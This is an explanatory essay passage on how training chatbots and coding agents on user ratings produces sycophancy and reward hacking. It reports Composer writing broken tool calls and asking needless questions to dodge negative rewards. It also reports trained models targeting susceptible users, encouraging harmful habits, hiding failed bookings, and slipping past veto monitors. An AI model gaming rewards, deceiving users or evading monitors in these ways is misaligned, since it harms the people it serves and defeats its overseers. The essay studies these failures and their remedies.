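OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. Graders then count how often 20 kinds of fault occur. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

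Of the 20 categories, the two closest to sycophancy are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The table shows the forecasts for GPT‑5.4's reasoning model, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | Previous model, live | Forecast | New model, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or similar beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

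Both forecasts were too low, the one for emotional reliance by a factor of three. The method did better on average. When the rate of a fault changed by at least half, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replayed conversations and the live product, which they may be able to fix.

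A replay of this kind could have helped in April 2025 if one of the graders had checked for sycophancy, because that grader would have counted flattering answers whether or not users liked them.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor retrains much faster than the other two companies. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

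1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through automated tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes live and produces the data for the next cycle.

One reason for the speed is that the reactions should come from the version being trained, or a very recent one. For example, if users complained that an old version explained too little, continuing to train on those complaints after the model had started explaining more could make it explain too much.

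In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and they are hard to assess because Jackson and colleagues don't give starting values, sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied message before, a 3.13% relative fall would bring that share to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%.

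The faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints. Fewer complaints could also mean that more users gave up without writing anything. Measuring whether code stays is more convincing on this point, because a bad edit that a user removes without complaining still counts against the model.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never received a negative reward.

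A small calculation shows why this paid off. Suppose that a good edit earns +1 and a bad one −1, and that the model has a probability p of getting the edit right. The average reward for trying is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the chance of success, p, is 30%, trying earns −0.4 on average. A broken tool call is discarded and earns 0, so breaking the call is better than trying whenever p is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures. If a broken call also earns −1, trying is better as long as there is any chance of success.

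In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was harder to recognise as a hack because asking questions is often desirable, such as when a request is vague. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, and the reward function never penalised asking too many questions. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring the model, when the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Jackson and colleagues write that they changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but they don't give details.

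OpenAI tracks a similar fault in ChatGPT that it calls "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. Williams and colleagues found 45 cases per 100,000 answers in GPT‑5.2 and about 18 in GPT‑5.4. They don't connect the fault with user feedback, so it may have a different cause.

After Meta trained its chatbot on users' reactions, it asked fewer questions because users gave hearts to messages that ended a conversation. Composer, by contrast, asked more because a question couldn't produce a rejected edit. Neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

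### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from a live product, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects users' reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that the hacking is also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated training task gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish will object, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw in the system.

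Software that simulates a user can be easier to manipulate than a person, and a programmer will notice when a file hasn't changed. But Composer's hacks worked on real users' data because Composer had to get past Cursor's software. A user who received a broken tool call may well have known that something was wrong, but the software discarded the example before the user's reaction could affect training. Cursor discovered the problem of needless questions through its own monitoring, and engineers can monitor simulated training too.

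Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That follows almost by definition, but the condition is hard to meet. Meta's hearts also came from real users, and the version that received 28% more of them scored lower on helpfulness. Real ChatGPT users in OpenAI's A/B test liked a model that the company withdrew days later.

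The argument is considerably stronger for code than for advice. A programmer can run the code, see an error message and delete the edit before the reaction reaches Cursor. In terms of the earlier calculation, a large share of misled users find out in time. Flattery doesn't help much, because praising a request won't fix a broken program. Even when users are too busy to rate anything, what they do with the code is some evidence of its quality.

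Users' reactions are an imperfect signal even for code, because some faults show up only much later. People who can't program may keep whatever appears to work. If an edit stays in the code for an hour, that is good evidence that it wasn't obviously broken, but much weaker evidence that it was secure or easy to maintain.

The user with the cold who asks about her amoxicillin can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code. She might send a dissatisfied follow-up if the chatbot corrects her, but she probably won't if it praises her. A developer who applied Cursor's second measure to medical advice would therefore see complaints fall as the chatbot became more agreeable. The first measure doesn't transfer well either, because a user who "keeps" bad advice by following it may never learn that it was bad.

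Public use exposed the sycophantic GPT‑4o quickly, which partly supports Cursor's argument. OpenAI cites user feedback among the signals that led it to act within three days of starting the release. But people at OpenAI had to interpret that feedback and decide that the model was at fault. A system that trained directly on every reaction from the same users could have made the model even more agreeable. At one version every five hours, it could have released about 14 versions in those three days.

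Cursor expects the feedback on Composer to change as the model takes on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours, so reactions will be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues think they will be clearer because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That is plausible when the result is a program with good tests. It is less certain when the model produces more code than the user is willing to read, because the user may then judge the work largely by the model's own summary.

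## What happens when a model learns from ratings over and over?

When a developer retrains a chatbot on users' ratings and releases it, the new version writes the answers that users rate next. A mistake from one round can therefore affect the next round's ratings and grow. This section covers retraining, not adaptation within a session.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers to mistaken users agree with them and the rest correct them. The chatbot writes two answers to each question, the user picks one, and the developer trains the next version to write answers like the picked ones. When the two answers differ, users pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. If p is the share of agreeable answers in one round, the share in the next round is

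p² + 2 · 0.6 · p(1 − p) = p + 0.2 · p(1 − p)

The first round raises the share only from 5% to 6%, which a developer could easily miss. But the share reaches 25% after 10 rounds, 71% after 20 and 96% after 30, even though users' preference for agreement never gets stronger. Thirty rounds would take two and a half years with monthly updates, but about six days with Cursor's five-hour cycle.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a more general version of this process, in which users' tastes also drift towards whatever the model produces. They prove that if the developer trains only on the picked answers, a kind of answer with a large enough initial advantage eventually replaces all the others. An earlier paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), showed that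 such training maximises the reward behind people's choices and amplifies any bias in that reward.

Mixing in data that users did not pick can stop the growth. Suppose the developer in the example above adds a fixed set of answers to every round, and 5% of those answers are agreeable. If the set makes up half of the training data, the chatbot's share of agreeable answers settles at 6%. The share settles at 15% if the set makes up a fifth of the data, and at 50% if it makes up a tenth. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough such data, the process settles at the same point wherever it starts.

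Errors don't always compound, even without this remedy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training, with new labels for the reward model each time. The gap between measured and true quality shrank over the rounds, and the improvement levelled off after about three. But those labels came from a simulated judge that defined true quality, so each new batch corrected earlier mistakes. Users who prefer answers that agree with them would repeat the same mistake in every batch. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when such a bias makes a learned reward favour agreement over correctness. In its experiments, the size of the bias in the reward predicted which way the model's behaviour would move.

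### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on how extreme the effects of repeated training on ratings can be. They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, drinking or violence | To encourage the habit |
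| Booking | The user wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

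The training repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to thousands of simulated users with different backgrounds and problems.
2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The software labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest.
4. A training method called KTO, which works with single labelled answers instead of pairs, made answers like those in the first group more likely and answers like those in the second less likely.
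5. The updated chatbot talked to the next group of users.

The chatbot was almost entirely harmless at first, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained model called the plan clever. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

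### Learning whom to mislead

In this first experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Most people who seek help with an addiction probably want honest advice, so Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward honesty and a minority reward encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and behaved properly with everyone else.

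A small calculation shows how this can pay off. Suppose that encouragement earns +1 from the susceptible 2% and −1 from everyone else, and that honest advice earns the opposite. A model that knows nothing about the user should be honest. But suppose that a certain phrase appears in the profiles of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. When the phrase appears, the probability that the user is susceptible is

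0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

Encouragement then averages 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30, and honesty averages −0.30. Training can therefore favour honesty in general but encouragement whenever the phrase appears.

In the main experiment, the cues were character traits in a short profile, such as being easily convinced by the therapist. But the cue can be unrelated to gullibility. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original traits. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

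The researchers' blog post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. If so, a large product is at greater risk. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in early 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million, though only those who leave ratings would influence the training.

### Why the standard tests missed it

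Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a test for toxic language and two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. The first sycophancy test measures whether accuracy changes when a remark such as "I think the answer is…" is added to a quiz question. The second measures whether feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like it or to have written it.

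Even the models trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change. The test questions contain none of the cues that triggered the harmful answers, so the model answered them as it would answer an ordinary user. A test on a random sample of users might also miss the harm. If the model misled every susceptible user and nobody else, harmful answers would rise by only 2 percentage points.

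In the comments on the blog post, the researchers guessed that adding the susceptible users' traits to the test questions would reveal much more sycophancy, but they hadn't tried it yet. A tester who doesn't know the cue would have to guess it, and a preference for red isn't an obvious guess.

### Remedies that fell short

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to every round. The examples came from two public safety datasets and in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced harmful answers only slightly but improved scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were.

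That seems to contradict the theory that a fixed set of good answers stabilises training. A likely explanation is that the safety data covered different conversations. A model can learn to be careful in those and still encourage a gambler whose profile suggests that encouragement will earn a thumbs-up.

The second remedy was a veto, in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction to spot harm, a longer one based on written principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried treating the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. All of these often reduced the harm, but none worked well everywhere, and combining them didn't give the sum of their benefits.

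One of the two reasons the veto failed was that it missed subtle harm in the booking and advice settings. The veto model could detect lies about failed bookings. It had access to the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding such errors as an example of deception. The chatbot stopped telling these lies and began to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

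In the therapy and politics settings, the veto model caught most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers attribute this to what the chatbot learns from the milder answers that remain. Suppose the veto removes every answer that approves of the amoxicillin. Among the remaining answers, one that sympathises and mentions viruses briefly may still get better ratings than one that explains them clearly. Training then favours softer answers, and the answers get softer each round until many would fail the veto. In the therapy setting, the share of conversations vetoed eventually rose to almost 100%.

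Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help either. Its written reasoning nearly always presented the harmful answer as good for the user, although the training had never involved written reasoning.

### How much the simulation shows, and what came later

The users in these experiments were unusually easy to exploit. It is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for the harmful choice in an advice setting to reliably lead to a good experience and better ratings. The software also labelled the one in eight conversations with the most extreme ratings, whereas real users rate far fewer answers and their ratings are subject to selection bias. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how often this would happen in a live product.

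Williams and colleagues did not run a trial with real users because of the cost and ethical problems. They point instead to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgments taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. The sycophantic GPT‑4o of April 2025 is evidence from a live product, though nobody has shown that it targeted particular users.

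Later simulations found similar trade-offs outside chatbots. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, deceptive marketing rose by 14.0% alongside a 6.3% rise in sales, and disinformation rose by 188.6% alongside a 7.5% rise in social media engagement. The 188.6% increase is relative, so if 1% of posts had contained disinformation before, about 2.9% would afterwards.

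*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) adds evidence that removing bad examples isn't enough. It studied a dataset of preferred and rejected answers that made a model more sycophantic. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen examples, less than 30% of the data, made the model as sycophantic as training on all of it. The tendency seems to be spread thinly across the data, which fits the explanation of why the veto failed.

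Using a second model to check training looks somewhat more promising than it did in 2024. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simple penalties often failed, but better-designed ones could in some cases cut unwanted behaviour to its level before training. Their tests included a medical chat that rewards agreeing with mistaken patients.

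### Learning every night

Williams and colleagues pooled the reactions of many users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp instead studied a small model that retrains every night on its work for a single user, as it might on a phone. Most experiments with repeated training cover only a few rounds, but this study included 127 runs that lasted between 14 days and a year, except for a short pilot.

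Most of the runs used a simulated online shop and the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B. Each day the model attempted 30 purchases, and a simulated user reacted in words. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and at night the software trained the model to repeat these "lessons". Regular exams scored, from 0 to 100, how well the model's purchases matched 50 unseen requests. The first experiment changed only the judge.

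| Who chose the lessons | Average on day 7 | Average on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict | Not reported | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 45 | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | About 14 | 14.2 |

The true outcome is a benchmark, since a deployed system usually doesn't know it. The stated verdict is the closest equivalent to a thumbs-up. It recorded directly whether the simulated user had praised the purchase, so there was no wording to misread, and this user praised only purchases that were exactly right. The verdicts were accurate but rare, with at most seven lessons per run in two weeks. Results varied widely around the average, with three runs reaching 54 to 61 and two staying at 14 to 19.

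When the model judged itself, it learned quickly and then lost most of what it had gained. Giving it the user's words made no clear difference. In a separate experiment, five runs of that version lasted a year. They peaked at about 52 on day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and averaged 5 at the end, with three at zero. A run that learned from the true outcome still scored 61 on day 365. Kongsilp tried designs meant to protect earlier learning, but they did not stop the decline.

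### Polite thanks for nothing

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate small model that read the user's reactions and never changed, so the shopping model couldn't influence how it was judged. The table compares three versions of the small model. The true outcome scored 62 to 63 in each experiment.

| Reader | Simulated users | Average on day 14 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Plain-spoken | 39.7 | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
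| Second | Sometimes polite or vague | 22.5 | Two at 55 and 57, three near 0 |
| Third, which first checks for a clear verdict | Sometimes polite or vague | 45.1 | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

The three runs that failed with the second reader all started failing on the first night. In one, the user had asked for loafers and the model had bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score of 100, and the model trained on its failed attempt. The three runs learned from one to three such replies that night, fell to 0–3 the next day and never recovered. Almost all their attempts failed from then on, and failures made up 96–100% of all their lessons.

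One bad lesson could do so much damage because runs with a reader had at most six lessons on the first night. Across all three readers, seven of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. None of the other 13 fell that low.

The third reader first checks whether the reaction gives a clear verdict on the result, and only then rates how good the result was. Sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort don't count as clear. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that were counted as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. But the test was not fully independent, because Kongsilp built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and its guidelines included an example almost identical to the reply about the loafers.

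*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also shows that accepting a failure affects training differently from missing a success. The researchers trained models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make mistakes. When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models began writing code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

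### Clean lessons that faded

Avoiding failures did not keep scores from falling over a longer period. Kongsilp extended the third reader's runs to 60 days. The four runs that had done well all scored at least 53 after two weeks. By day 30 their scores had dropped to between 36 and 44, and at the end the best of them scored 22 and the worst 9, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures.

The reader was so cautious that it accepted only 10–13% of the model's good attempts. These runs received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when lessons were selected using the true outcome. Runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains for two weeks, so the shortage of lessons may not explain these results on its own. A run that learned from the true outcome but received only two lessons a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp hasn't done one.

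### Thanks from customers who couldn't see

The simulated shoppers knew whether the purchase was right, but in Kongsilp's last experiment the customer saw only the conversation. That experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent has to change bookings or orders in a database, so it can make a mistake that the customer never notices. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and the third reader judged how each conversation ended.

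The reader interpreted the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures because the customers had sincerely thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. In the three runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of exam tasks solved fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

An 80% failure rate among thanked conversations is about what one would expect from an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks if customers thank it equally often after successes and failures. If the agent solved 90% of its tasks, only a tenth of those conversations would be failures. The result therefore depends heavily on how weak these models were, and a leading chatbot trained in the same way would start by learning from far fewer failures.

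For airline bookings, the thanks were misleading. Before any training, the reader found approval after 6% of the successful tasks and 30% of the failed ones. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and customers probably don't often thank it for that. The correct answer to the question from the user with the cold is also unwelcome.

Learning from the true outcome also lowered the larger model's overall score, from 23% to 13%, so poor feedback can't explain all of the decline on this test. The model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. About three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, which may have narrowed its skills. With three runs per condition, the difference between final scores of 4% and 13% is not statistically significant.

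Repeated learning from real people's feedback has worked in settings where people could see the result. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) improved a model over many rounds of a game in which it had to work out what people were referring to. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) used a similar cycle, in which users could press buttons to give feedback while they watched an agent carry out their instructions. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on real people's reactions, but those came from a fixed collection of conversations, so the results don't show what happens when a model keeps training on reactions to its own new answers.

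### Does the share of failures decide the outcome?

Kongsilp found that, among the 97 two-week shopping runs with at least one lesson, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the runs by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs that learned from the true outcome.

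The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges. A model that has collapsed can only produce failures, so any further lessons must be failures too. Among the runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures was a weak predictor of which would do well. The comparison of first nights is stronger evidence, because all the models started with about the same skill.

It is also unclear how far the shopping results apply to harder skills. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, it bought something 99% of the time. But the average quality of its purchases did not improve (from 67 to 63), so most of what it learned was to press "Buy Now". The runs that collapsed had stopped buying things. A habit this simple may be much easier to teach and to destroy with one lesson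 than a harder skill such as knowledge of antibiotics.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the polite shoppers. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. Most conditions had three to five runs. The judges also weren't compared under quite the same conditions, since the shopping model got a second try after a bad attempt with every judge except the true outcome.

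### Politeness and flattery

In the shop failures, the user was disappointed but said "thank you" anyway. Training on that reaction taught the model to buy nothing, which would disappoint the next user too. Sycophancy also involves a misleading "thank you", but here the model wasn't learning to please anyone. In the therapy experiment, by contrast, the simulated users liked the answers that encouraged them, and training produced more such answers.

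A developer could tell flattery from misread politeness by watching satisfaction over time. Answer quality should fall in both cases, but satisfaction rises if the model is learning to flatter and should fall if it is learning from misread politeness. A better reader of reactions helps with misread politeness, as the third one did, but it would make flattery worse by identifying more precisely what users enjoy. Neither a better reader nor less polite customers would have fixed the customer-service test, where people were sincere but didn't know what had happened.

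Thumbs buttons probably make it less common for politeness to be mistaken for approval, since a user who says thanks out of courtesy doesn't have to press one, but Kongsilp didn't test this. This mistake also doesn't inherently favour agreement. If the user with the cold politely thanked the chatbot for an accurate explanation she disliked, a system that took her thanks as approval would reinforce that explanation.

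## Which changes make ratings reward accuracy rather than agreement?

Interpreting users' reactions more precisely doesn't help when users sincerely prefer the wrong answer. A developer can instead change the rating question, when users answer it, what the ratings may influence, or how training turns them into a reward. Asking later and correcting the reward mainly help when retraining the model. Asking separate questions and limiting what ratings may influence could also work within a session.

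### Asking about accuracy separately

Sycophancy may arise partly because a single reward mixes complaints about incorrect content with complaints about social discomfort, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) argues without testing the idea. With separate buttons for accuracy, usefulness and tone, the developer could decide how much each one counts:

reward = w₁ · accurate + w₂ · useful + w₃ · pleasant

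A user who gives a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down decides how much each quality of the answer counts, probably without thinking about it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated such weights. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts, most of them written by language models, an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A developer who trained on the overall score would therefore give accuracy little weight.

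Separate questions let the developer give accuracy more weight, but they only help if people can judge accuracy separately, and the crowdworkers often couldn't. Some texts answered a different request, which made them irrelevant but no less factual, yet the crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes this as the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects how people judge each attribute. It gives the example of people mistaking fluency for truth.

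A confident tone had a similar influence. Hosking and colleagues had models write assertive and hesitant answers, and checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and more in assertive answers. They also thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the hesitant answers contained fewer.

An accuracy button could therefore backfire. Suppose mistaken users mark a correction as accurate 50% of the time and an answer that agrees with them 70% of the time. Giving the button more weight would then reward agreement more. The button may be more useful for deciding which answers to check. The developer could send answers marked "inaccurate" to a fact-checker and use complaints about tone to change only the tone.

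There is little evidence from real chatbot users on which changes make ratings reward accuracy. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback forms of 32 AI products and tested a new form with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. They describe user research on such forms as scarce, and they studied whether people can find and understand a form, not whether the resulting ratings are accurate. They cite an experiment in which feedback on particular parts of a system was more useful for training than feedback on its overall output. But no published study seems to have randomly given users either a single thumb rating or several buttons and then compared the accuracy of the retrained models.

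### Who rates, and in what role

How developers collect preferences may matter as much as the number of buttons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compares three public datasets of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from different models. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries compare four answers at a time.

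The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is the most worrying, because agreement with a valid claim is usually deserved. In that row, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. This suggests the preference for undeserved agreement isn't fixed, but the datasets differ in their questions, answers and raters, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The researchers suggest rebalancing the data so that agreement doesn't dominate where users need correcting,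 but they didn't train a model on such data.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers a possible explanation, still a conjecture, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question, and may hold the misconception, also rates the answer. If this is right, end-of-turn ratings are especially prone to the bias, because the person who asked is always the one rating.

### Asking after the consequences

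A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. A chatbot can earn a high rating by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove the second option by showing the rater the outcome first. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate them:

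1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. The simulator reveals the consequence, such as a new television lacking the resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one, and training makes the chatbot's advice more like the advice in that one.

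The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described it. Even if the simulator is wrong about the world, the chatbot can no longer raise its reward by misleading the customer about what will happen.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

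| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.)

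The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which is well within chance for groups of this size. An A/B test based on end-of-turn ratings would therefore have missed a large difference in how well the two chatbots served people. The test also shows why timing matters for the 43% threshold calculated earlier. Misleading buyers stops being popular when every misled buyer finds out before rating.

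These are strong results for shopping, where a single fact settles whether the advice was good, but they are weaker evidence about sycophancy in general. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667. The order is encouraging, but the differences are small.

Even the real outcome would mislead the user with the cold, because she will probably recover with or without antibiotics. A simulation could show her both outcomes, but this would work only if the simulator correctly modeled that antibiotics don't treat colds. A developer with such a simulator could also use it to check the chatbot's answer directly.

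### Using rare long-term ratings

Hindsight ratings arrive too late to improve the next answer in a session, and a developer will probably receive fewer of them than end-of-turn ratings. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should still measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards a user's goals, some of which existing psychological questionnaires can capture. They acknowledge that it is hard to work out which action caused a delayed result, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. If a user asks for advice 30 times in a month and then reports regret, the developer can't tell from the report which answer was at fault.

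Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, reduce this problem by first using plentiful short-term data to produce a few reasonable versions of the system. A bandit then uses the rare long-term ratings only to choose among those versions. In an idealised example, short-term data had already determined 49 of 50 parameters, and learning the last one took 98% fewer long-term observations than learning all 50 from scratch.

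This could be practical, since by the earlier calculation about 768 ratings are enough to tell a 60% approval rate from a 50% one. A developer might collect that many delayed ratings in a follow-up survey, but would find it much harder to collect the 100,000 positive reactions that Meta used to train its reward model.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the idea on five-turn conversations. They trained a Llama-2-7B model that could put more weight on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the bandit learned which setting to use for a simulated child or a simulated expert. One language model simulated the user and rated single turns, while a larger one scored whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Choosing the setting by the whole-conversation score gave the highest satisfaction. Optimising single turns did worse because some answers that seemed acceptable on their own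 made the conversation harmful.

This is fairly weak evidence about accuracy. The bandit chose between only two settings, the users and judges were simulated, and the experiment didn't measure whether the answers were true. Five turns of agreement can also leave a user satisfied with the whole conversation, so waiting longer to ask for a rating helps only if the user learns something in the meantime.

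### Letting ratings choose only the style

A developer could also let ratings influence length, format and tone but not the chatbot's position on factual questions. No published experiment seems to have compared this rule with unrestricted ratings, so the case for it rests on reasoning about the design.

Within a session, the software could first determine the factual content of an answer, then apply the user's preferred style and check that no claim or warning was lost.

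For retraining, the developer could compare only answers that make the same claims. If both answers to the user with the cold include the explanation about viruses, its contribution to the reward cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a preference for the kinder answer doesn't directly train the reward model to penalise the explanation.

It may still learn that kinder answers are better in general and later give a high score to a kind but wrong answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* shows one way this could happen. The researchers asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The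 rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge that followed these rules. For each of 20 values, they compared rules that emphasised the value with rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with rules that emphasised the value and 36.9% with rules that favoured its opposite. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. For supportiveness, it reached 6 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Rewarding a pleasant tone can therefore cause sycophancy if the rules define that tone carelessly, but it doesn't have to.

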